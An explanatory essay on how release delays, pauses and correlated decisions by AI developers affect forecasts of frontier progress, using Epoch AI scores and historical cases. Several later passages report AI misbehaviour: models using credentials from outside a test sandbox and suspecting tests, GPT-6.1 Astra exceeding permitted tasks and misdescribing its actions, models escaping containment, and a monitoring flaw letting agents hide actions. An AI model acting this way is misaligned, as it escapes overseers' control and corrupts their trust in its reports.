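| First Claude | Summer 2022 | November 2022 (ChatGPT), March 2023 (Claude, at first for businesses) | OpenAI, then Anthropic | More safety testing, and a wish not to start a race |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | February 2023 (inside Bing), March 2023 (ChatGPT) | Microsoft, then OpenAI | Safety testing and improvement |
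| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | June 2026 (Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards) | Anthropic | Criminals could use its skill at finding software flaws |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | OpenAI | It exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done |

Developers seldom say when they finished a system, so the second column gives the latest date by which each one must have existed. Some waits were therefore longer than the table shows. ChatGPT was also released months after its underlying model finished training, which OpenAI says happened in early 2022.

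GPT-2 is the only case here in which a developer held back a model's weights, which anyone can copy once they are published; the other cases involve access to a running product. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 in February 2019 and larger ones in May and August, watching for misuse between releases. That August, two recent graduates of Brown University recreated the largest version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published it. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave people nine months to prepare for machine-written text, but during the last three, anyone could download the recreated model.

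### Why Google's chatbot stayed inside

The fullest account of Google's decision not to release its chatbot Meena is a Wall Street Journal report of March 2023, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, started Meena as a side project in about 2018. His team wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, then the chatbot's product manager, said Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's AI principles.

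The team then built LaMDA, a successor with more data and computing power. De Freitas and Noam Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to it, to offer a public demonstration, and to build it into the Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives wouldn't approve the demonstration. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, instead showed an audience two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. De Freitas and Shazeer left that year to start Character.AI. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, the company considered releasing a version in May 2022 and dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused a controversy.

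Current and former employees told the Journal that, besides safety, executives feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Nemade later gave a similar account in Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, blaming worries about public relations and the memory of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler.

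Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research in those years, has given his own explanation. It made news in August 2026, when he left the company and Hindustan Times (2026) reported on a clip of him describing the chatbot. His wording matches an interview that he and Shazeer gave to Patel just after the NeurIPS conference of December 2024. Hindustan Times says Google had the chatbot a year before ChatGPT. Dean told Patel only that employees enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic lockdowns, which fits the earlier date of the Meena paper.

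Dean said Google kept Meena internal because it got facts wrong, which mattered a great deal to a company that judged it as a search engine, and because it sometimes said offensive things. He admitted that Google hadn't appreciated how useful a chatbot could be for things nobody would ask a search engine to do, such as drafting a letter to a vet or summarising a text. Even so, he thought it was "not a bad path" for Google to take its time, and when he asked himself whether it would have liked to release a chatbot sooner, he answered only "maybe".

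Dean was Google's chief scientist when he said this, and high standards are a more flattering reason for a delay than fear of losing advertising revenue. But documents from before ChatGPT partly support him. Google published its AI principles in 2018, and two of its vice presidents wrote in 2021 that reducing the risks of systems like LaMDA was their highest priority. The admission also doesn't help him, so it is probably sincere.

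It may still be partly hindsight. By 2021 start-ups were already selling marketing copy written by GPT-3, so Google could have seen that people would pay for a program that drafts text. Shazeer's answer to a related question in the same interview may be closer to how the decision looked at the time. He said Google probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, and often saw it in what other companies were doing.

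### Hassabis and the longer stay in the lab

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wishes the wait had been much longer. He told the Guardian in 2025 that he would have "left it in the lab for longer" if he'd had his way, and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a spring 2026 interview, the video journalist Abram read the remark back to him and asked what had been lost because of the change.

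Hassabis said that ideally the best scientists would work together on the last stages of building human-level AI and understand each step before taking the next. He compared this to CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments fund jointly, and thought this approach might take "a decade or even two decades longer". Meanwhile, the public would benefit from narrow systems like AlphaFold. He said ChatGPT had instead locked everyone into a "ferocious" commercial race.

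He also listed benefits of the race. Progress is faster, the public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and people can get used to AI gradually. Millions of users also find faults that in-house tests would miss.

Hassabis favoured caution before ChatGPT overtook the laboratory he runs, so his view did not come from losing the first round of the race. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls interviewing him a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, when Hassabis said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". He is also more credible because he praises OpenAI and lists benefits of the race. But the early interview can't confirm his detailed plan for a CERN, which he presents as the view he had held for decades.

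DeepMind's record suggests that one careful laboratory couldn't have produced the world Hassabis describes alone. It kept its language model Gopher private for a year, and in September 2022 it published a paper on a chatbot called Sparrow without releasing the chatbot to the public. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hassabis's plan needed every leading developer, and probably their governments too, to agree to wait.

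Dubach argues in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* that the wait would have produced more science. He estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost less than $1 million to train, compared with $78 million for GPT-4, and concludes that science had enough money but lacked people and attention, which chatbots then took away. He rejects the objection that chatbots paid for data centres and attracted talent, because scientists need different equipment and skills.

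The cost comparison is a good argument against the view that chatbots had to come first to pay for AlphaFold. The claim that chatbots took resources away from science is weaker. One of Dubach's examples of what DeepMind achieves when left alone is AlphaEvolve, which found a faster way to run part of Google's Gemini models. But AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its candidate programs, so it depends on the kind of model he blames for the distraction.

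### What a later ChatGPT would have changed

If ChatGPT had appeared in November 2023 instead of November 2022, and nobody else had released a similar product in the meantime, the first thing missing would have been public attention. OpenAI said a million people signed up within five days of the actual release, and the bank UBS estimated that 100 million were using ChatGPT each month by January 2023. Developers had been able to pay for access to GPT-3 since 2020, but few other people had tried a large language model before ChatGPT.

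OpenAI's revenue grew quickly after ChatGPT drew public attention. The company reportedly earned about $28 million in 2022. It began selling a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription in February 2023, and by October it was reportedly earning at a rate of $1.3 billion a year. Most of that money came either from ChatGPT or from businesses that had heard of OpenAI because of it.

Investment rose steeply as well. The figures for private investment come from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report.

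| | Before or around ChatGPT's release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | $1 billion in 2019, reportedly $2 billion more by the end of 2022 | Reportedly $10 billion, January 2023 |
| Large investments in Anthropic | $580 million, April 2022 | Up to $6 billion from Amazon and Google, September and October 2023 |
| Private investment in generative AI worldwide | About $3 billion in 2022 | $25 billion in 2023 |
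| Nvidia's sales to data centres | $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023 | $18.4 billion in the quarter to January 2024 |

Not all of this was due to ChatGPT. OpenAI and Microsoft were already in advanced talks about more funding in October 2022, according to press reports from that month, and OpenAI had shown Microsoft GPT-4 that summer. Investors had also begun to notice generative AI. That month Stability AI, known for its image generator, raised $101 million, and Jasper, which sold marketing copy based on GPT-3, raised $125 million. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and would have impressed investors even without ChatGPT. Total private investment in AI fell slightly in 2023, so some of the new money for language models was diverted from other kinds of AI.

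The effect on rivals is easier to see because we know when they made their decisions. Fortune (2023) reported on 1 February that Google had told one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Five days later, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft held an event where it showed a chatbot in its Bing search engine. By early March, Fortune found, Google's employees were questioning Pichai about the plan after a demonstration of Bard had gone badly. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* cites a Bloomberg report that Google was "stuffing" generative AI into more products, a description Google disputed. In April, Google merged its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis.

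Google had cited safety and accuracy for three years as reasons for holding back its chatbot, and LaMDA still made things up in early 2023. Google told the Journal that it often reconsidered the conditions for releasing products, and that there was so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if the chatbot wasn't perfect. Google came close to admitting that ChatGPT had led it to relax its standards for release. But Google had been demonstrating search products with generative AI internally since early 2022, so a later release of ChatGPT would have slowed this work but not necessarily stopped it.

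Without ChatGPT, the effect on regulation would probably have been smaller in the European Union than in the United States and Britain. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the draft that EU governments adopted a week after ChatGPT's release already mentioned general-purpose AI. The European Parliament added specific duties for developers of large models in June 2023. Without ChatGPT, these duties might have been weaker or come in a later law. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 and the British AI safety summit that November owed much more to the sudden public interest, and both would probably have come later.

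### What would have stayed the same

Researchers would still have had the methods. Google had published the transformer, OpenAI had described GPT-3, and in early 2022 OpenAI published a paper on using human judgements to train a language model to follow instructions, which is most of the method behind ChatGPT. GPT-4, LaMDA and the first Claude already existed. If all three had stayed private for another year, their developers could have kept improving them and training their successors.

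The frontier would therefore have lost less time than the public. In the earlier calculation, training compute grew 4.1 times a year, with higher spending contributing a factor of 2.9 and better chips the rest. If the lack of a popular chatbot had frozen training budgets for a whole year while chips kept improving, the frontier would have fallen behind by

$$\frac{\ln 2.9}{\ln 4.1} \approx 0.75 \text{ years}$$

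or nine months. A complete freeze is unlikely, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 before any of ChatGPT's revenue arrived. The difficulty would have come later. If a developer spends $78 million on training in 2022 and 2.9 times as much each year after that, the bill is $226 million in 2023, $656 million in 2024 and $1.9 billion in 2025. Google could have paid that from its advertising income. OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors, who would have wanted to see customers first. A late ChatGPT would have done little to the models of 2023 and perhaps a good deal to those of 2025, and it would have strengthened Google's position against the start-ups.

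### Would another company have released a chatbot?

All this assumes that nobody else would have filled the gap, which is doubtful. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had rushed to release ChatGPT because they worried that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, the delay would have been three and a half months.

It is harder to say what would have happened if OpenAI had kept waiting. At least three other developers (Google, DeepMind and Anthropic) had a capable chatbot by the autumn of 2022 and hadn't opened it to the public. Google had gone 34 months without releasing one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, divides one by the number of trials plus two. It gives Google a 1 in 36 chance of a release in any month, or 29% over a year. If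 three developers each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would release a chatbot within a year is

$$1 - \left(\frac{35}{36}\right)^{36} \approx 64\%$$

The three developers weren't independent, as this assumes. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, and all three had a reason to let somebody else go first. Google had its search business to protect, and Anthropic has said it didn't want to set off a race. If each was waiting for another to move, adding more developers does little to make a release more likely. On the other hand, chatbots were improving quickly, so Google's refusal to release Meena in 2020 is a poor guide to what it would have done with a much better system in 2023.

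The estimate also leaves out companies that had already released chatbots. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and Character.AI opened its own chatbot the following month. Character.AI existed partly because Google's caution had driven out the people who wanted to release LaMDA. Neither chatbot drew a reaction close to ChatGPT's. BlenderBot was much less capable, and Character.AI offered conversation with invented and famous characters instead of help with work.

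A chatbot release by another company was almost certain, since one had already happened, but a release that changed the industry was not. That kind of release required a good model, a free and simple page, and a company willing to accept embarrassing mistakes. Even OpenAI didn't know it had all three. Hassabis told Abram that he thought nobody had expected ChatGPT to spread as it did. Without OpenAI, a delay of six to eighteen months seems a fair guess. New start-ups could use published methods, and engineers who wanted to release chatbots could leave the companies that wouldn't.

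### Waiting in 2026

By 2026, a developer that held back its best system usually had another one to sell. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview only with security partners, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). Ordinary subscribers got Claude Fable on 9 June, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same model with different safeguards.

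The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that a less capable Claude model answers when a Fable user asks for help breaking into a computer system or with most kinds of biology research, and that organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic has widened access to Mythos in steps, most recently on 30 November, when its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced access for vetted government security teams.

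This arrangement gives defenders a head start in finding flaws in their software and still lets Anthropic earn money from the same model. It does much less to address faults in the model's own behaviour. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program, on tasks that mostly required escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the public received that model five months before the version that did far better on this test. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than most earlier models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its good result harder to trust.

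OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release on 28 September because of the model's behaviour. In internal tests, the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes described its actions inaccurately, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI never released that version. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

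OpenAI's customers lost little in the meantime. They still had GPT-6 Astra, and in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from the same generation. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matches GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. OpenAI was still under strong pressure to replace the cancelled model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The case can't show how long OpenAI would have waited with nothing else to sell.

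## What dependence on particular developers means for forecasts

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI's next flagship model by a few weeks. Forecasters need to know whether such decisions also hold back the frontier, or whether another developer would have reached the same level at about the same time. Those who extend a trend line assume that individual decisions don't matter much. One way to check this assumption is to delete a developer from the record and see how much progress remains.

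### The record without OpenAI

Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. For each OpenAI model that set a record, the table below gives the number of days until another developer released a model with a higher score. It uses data as of 1 September 2026, which don't include GPT-6 Astra or later models.

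| OpenAI model | Released | Score | First higher score from another developer | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 72 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 38 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 |
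| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 161 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 |
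| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

The median lag is 104 days. Nobody has repeated GPT-4's lead of almost a year, but the lags since then show no steady decline.

A simpler version of this calculation counts only models that set a record for the whole field, which can overestimate the lag. After o1-mini, no other developer set a record until Gemini 2.5 Pro, 200 days later. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-mini's score after 130 days, but OpenAI had already released o1, so R1 never held the record and isn't counted.

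Individual rows are less exact than they look, because each score has a margin of error of roughly one to three points and Epoch AI re-estimates the scores as new results come in. In September's data, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 0.15 points below o3. In the data for an earlier Epoch comparison, it scored 0.16 points above o3. Using that earlier data would cut o3's lag from 216 days to 84 and GPT-5.2 Pro's from 126 to 56. GPT-5.5 Pro's 47-day lag also depends on which edition of Epoch's scores is used, because another edition put Claude Fable 5 slightly below it. A typical lag of three or four months is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

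These gaps are also measured between public products, so they can differ from the gaps between laboratories. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview by March 2026 but didn't open it to the public, so it may have been level with OpenAI at a time when the table shows it months behind.

OpenAI held the record for 1,020 of the 1,267 days between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026, about 80% of the time. Deleting all of its models does not change the measured progress between June 2024 and June 2026, even though OpenAI led for most of that period. The frontier rises by 32.5 points either way, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the record at the start of the period and Claude Fable 5 set it at the end.

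### What the deletion leaves out

That conclusion is hard to believe, because the calculation deletes OpenAI's models but keeps everything its rivals learned from them. It also keeps Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to start it. Anthropic's models end seven of the thirteen lags in the table.

Deleting both companies has a larger effect. On 1 September 2026, the best remaining model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 157.3. The real frontier had passed that level in early March, six months earlier. No other developer had matched GPT-5.4 Pro or GPT-5.5 Pro.

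Reasoning models show how much influence on rivals could matter. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI released the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Suppose that without OpenAI, nobody would have developed reasoning models until $D$ years later, and that progress would have stayed at 6 points a year until then. The frontier would have fallen behind by $(14 - 6)D$ points. At the faster rate, that is a delay of

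$$\frac{14 - 6}{14}\,D \approx 0.57\,D$$

years. If the discovery had come a year later, the frontier would now be about seven months behind. The calculation gives no delay if somebody else would have made the discovery at the same time.

A full year looks too long. In August 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley had already reported that letting a model compute for longer could help more than making it larger. OpenAI hid the full text of o1's reasoning, so rivals could see that the method worked but couldn't study its steps. DeepSeek still passed o1-mini within 130 days. Either DeepSeek was already close or knowing that the method worked was enough. The same ambiguity applies to the cryptographers who found a practical cipher within a year of reading that one should exist.

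OpenAI may not have caused the whole acceleration either. A second analysis by Epoch AI, with data going back to December 2021, dates the change to April 2024, five months before o1, when the pace went from about 8 points a year to about 15. The scores are noisy enough that the two dates may be consistent, but if April is right, something other than o1 must have started the acceleration.

Influence on rivals is therefore probably worth between zero and seven months in this case, but it could be worth much more in others. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google reversed a three-year policy of keeping its own chatbot inside the company, and comparing scores would not show OpenAI's influence on that decision.

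### How quickly others catch up

Epoch AI counts 17 models that held the top score between GPT-4 and June 2026. They stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Developers held the lead for longer than individual models did, because OpenAI often replaced its own model. In the September data, the lead passed from one developer to another only nine times. OpenAI led for unbroken runs of 200, 216 and 180 days, and only Anthropic and Google ever took the lead from it.

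Developers outside that group of three also matter for forecasts, because they could continue if the leaders stopped. Many of them publish their models' weights, and nobody can withdraw weights that others have downloaded. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best of these open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

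The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

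Newer figures, most of them for narrower skills, are close to the stricter estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could attack computer systems. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result for GLM-5.3 from October, and a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones, whether or not their weights are public.

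| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| Open and closed models, cyberattacks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyberattacks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
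| Chinese and American models, general capability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Even these figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. Six or seven months is a reasonable estimate of how far back the frontier would move if every closed developer disappeared, but it doesn't cover how fast the open developers would then advance.

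### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 some of the leading developers briefly paused some of their training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on models meant for release for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

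OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

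At 14 points a year, scores on Epoch's index rise 0.4 points in 11 days and 0.5 in two weeks. Both amounts are smaller than the margin of error on a single model's score, so nobody could detect these pauses in the index even if they delayed every later model by their full length. The new restrictions could matter more if they slow each later training run, but OpenAI has not published anything that could be used to estimate the slowdown.

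Some developers have also called for the industry to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

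On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI resumed training two days later. The firm commitments made up to that point concerned inspection and control, and a company could keep all of them without slowing its training.

More pauses are plausible. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

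### The case that single choices wash out

Pauses have been short and rivals have caught up quickly, which supports the view that forecasters can ignore individual companies. If one developer stops, a rival reaches the same level within about a hundred days and the trend continues. A company that stops for longer loses customers and investors, so it has a strong reason to resume. This is close to Christiano's 2021 view that progress is gradual in a field with many well-funded competitors.

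Customers can switch quickly too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. They say that a year and a half earlier, DeepSeek-R1 had drawn a great deal of attention but nobody used it for economically valuable work.

However, the followers' past speed may have depended on having someone to follow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It examines whether companies with so little compute can keep up in other ways, such as by hiring talented people or by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation stops helping once the follower's model matches the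 leader's. If the leaders stopped, companies that rely on distillation would have to pay for experiments they can now skip because of others' work.

Competition reliably limits the effect of any one company's decisions when there are many competitors, but only three developers have led Epoch's index since GPT-4. Rivals can usually make up for a single company that pauses for its own reasons, but not if the companies tend to stop at the same time.

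### Why it matters whether developers stop together

Suppose developer $i$ is $\ell_i$ months behind the leader and pauses for $p_i$ months. If the developers don't influence one another, the frontier reaches any later level when the first of them gets there, so the delay is

$$\text{delay} = \min_i\,(\ell_i + p_i)$$

For the leader, $\ell$ is zero. Suppose a second developer is 3 months behind and a third is 7 months behind. If only the leader pauses for a year, the frontier is delayed by 3 months. If the second developer also pauses for that year, the delay is 7 months. The delay reaches the full 12 months only if all three pause.

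Suppose, for illustration, that each of three developers has a 20% chance of pausing for a year. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all three pause is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Their decisions might instead have a shared cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that makes all three pause. To keep each developer's total chance of pausing at 20%, its chance when the event doesn't happen must be (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or 11.1%. The probability that all three pause is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or 10.1%.

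| Who pauses for a year | Delay at the frontier | Probability if independent | Probability with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the leader | None | 80% | 80% |
| The leader but not the second developer | 3 months | 16% | 8.9% |
| The leader and the second, but not the third | 7 months | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| All three | 12 months | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The average delay only doubles, from 0.8 to 1.6 months, but a full-year delay becomes more than twelve times as likely. A forecaster who studied each company separately and got all three probabilities right could still badly misjudge the risk of delay at the frontier.

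The leading AI developers share several sources of risk. Epoch AI notes that every model at the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States, so one government could stop all the leaders. They also compete for the same chips and investors, and because they train and test their models in similar ways, they may run into the same problems. In 2026 agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and both companies paused some training in August. That is only one episode, but it is what one would expect if the companies' risks were correlated. A flaw in shared software such as Brotli could also let agents at several companies escape containment in the same way.

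Rivalry, by contrast, could make a joint pause even less likely than 0.8%, because if one company pauses, the others have a chance to take the lead and may work harder. Agreements can make a joint pause more likely. If each company promises to slow down only if the others do, they will probably either all slow down or all carry on. The calls to pace development could therefore make progress harder to forecast, whether or not they succeed.

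Good news can be correlated too. Shulman's argument that many contributions average out holds only if they are independent. If every pair of $N$ contributions has a correlation of $\rho$, they average out only as well as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A hundred contributions with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine, and no number of contributions could be worth more than ten. Researchers who use the same chips, read the same papers and adopt the same new method within months of each other are likely to have some correlation. Progress can then speed up or slow down everywhere at once, as it may have done with reasoning models.

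### When a trend line is a good forecast

Extending a trend works best when the forecast period is much shorter than the record behind it, the trend's causes seem likely to continue, and several developers are close to the front, so that one company's decision can't stop progress. Epoch's current trend covers 21 months and meets these conditions for a forecast a few months ahead. It predicts a score of about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. It is much weaker evidence about 2030. The trend also partly reflects OpenAI's release schedule, because ten of the thirteen models behind it are OpenAI's.

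The interval is valid only if the line stays the same. To calculate the interval, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled sets of scores and added the usual scatter of models around it. This accounts for noisy measurements and models that are a little better or worse than expected, but not for a new method that changes the slope.

The older trend, for models without reasoning, shows how much that can matter. In mid-December 2024, the top of its 90% interval was 139.2, and o1 scored 142.7. Extended to June 2026, the older trend gives about 144 points, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The error of almost 19 points is more than a year of progress, even at the faster rate. Epoch drew the older trend line afterwards, using models released up to February 2025, so somebody forecasting in September 2024 would have had even less data.

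A trend also depends on its starting point and scale. In one of Epoch's analyses, progress rose from 6 to 14 points a year, a 2.3-fold increase. In the other, it rose from 8 to 15, a 1.9-fold increase, because that analysis starts earlier and puts the break at a different date. A point is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and nobody knows whether the next twenty points will take as much work or matter as much. Measured efficiency gains have the same weakness. With the LSTM and the transformer, for example, the apparent rate of progress depended on which older design was the baseline.

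The least visible assumption is that spending will keep growing. Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and better chips account for a factor of only about 1.41. That is 24% of the growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.41 / ln 4.1), and larger budgets supply the rest. If half of the 14 points a year comes from growing compute and half from better methods, progress would slow to 8.7 points a year (7 + 0.24 × 7) if budgets stopped growing. If all 14 points come from growing compute, it would slow to 3.4 points a year.

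The line on the chart will continue only if a few companies keep deciding to nearly triple their spending each year, even though it looks like a natural process. Methods whose benefits grow with compute increase this dependence, because they too would help less if budgets stopped growing.

### How to forecast conditionally on decisions

A forecaster can make these assumptions visible by forecasting each case separately and then combining them:

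$$P(\text{milestone}) = \sum_k P(\text{decision}_k)\, P(\text{milestone} \mid \text{decision}_k)$$

If Epoch's trend continues beyond the end of its chart, the frontier will reach 180 points in mid-September 2027. Applying the invented pause probabilities to this date, and ignoring every other source of uncertainty, gives the following forecast.

| Frontier reaches 180 points | If pauses are independent | With a shared cause |
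|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 80% | 80% |
| December 2027 | 16% | 8.9% |
| April 2028 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| September 2028 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The most likely date is the same in both columns. But to be 95% sure of allowing enough time, a forecaster needs an interval that runs to December 2027 if pauses are independent, or to September 2028 if they share a cause. An interval should generally allow a few extra months for the loss of one developer. It should also include the full length of a joint pause if the chance of one is greater than the chance of a date later than the interval allows.

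Separate forecasts are also easier to correct. If every company pauses for a year and the frontier reaches 180 points in September 2028, the forecast for that case will have been right, even though the headline date was off by a year. With a single combined date, nobody could tell whether the forecaster had misjudged the technology or the companies.

Uncertainty about the rate of progress widens the interval further, mostly on the late side. Gaining 28 points takes 2 years at 14 points a year, 1.3 years at 22, and 4.7 years at 6. An uncertainty of 8 points a year in either direction therefore means the date could be up to about nine months earlier or 32 months later. A forecast date should normally have a longer tail on the late side, unless there is good reason to think acceleration is much more likely than slowing.

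### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depends on particular developers more openly than most forecasts. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. The story has two endings, depending on whether the committee overseeing OpenBrain decides to keep using a system that the company's researchers suspect of working against them.

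The scenario's assumption about the gap between developers was fairly accurate. In eleven of the twelve cases after GPT-4 in the table of OpenAI's records, rivals caught up in less than six months, which is in or below the lower half of the scenario's range, and they matched o3 in about seven. But the same gap matters much more in the scenario than it does today, because OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. If a company is working ten times as fast as usual, a rival three months behind has 30 months' worth of ordinary progress to make up. The argument that competition cancels out the effects of individual choices would then fail when those choices matter most. Whether AI can speed up research that much is disputed, and a rival with similar systems would also speed up.

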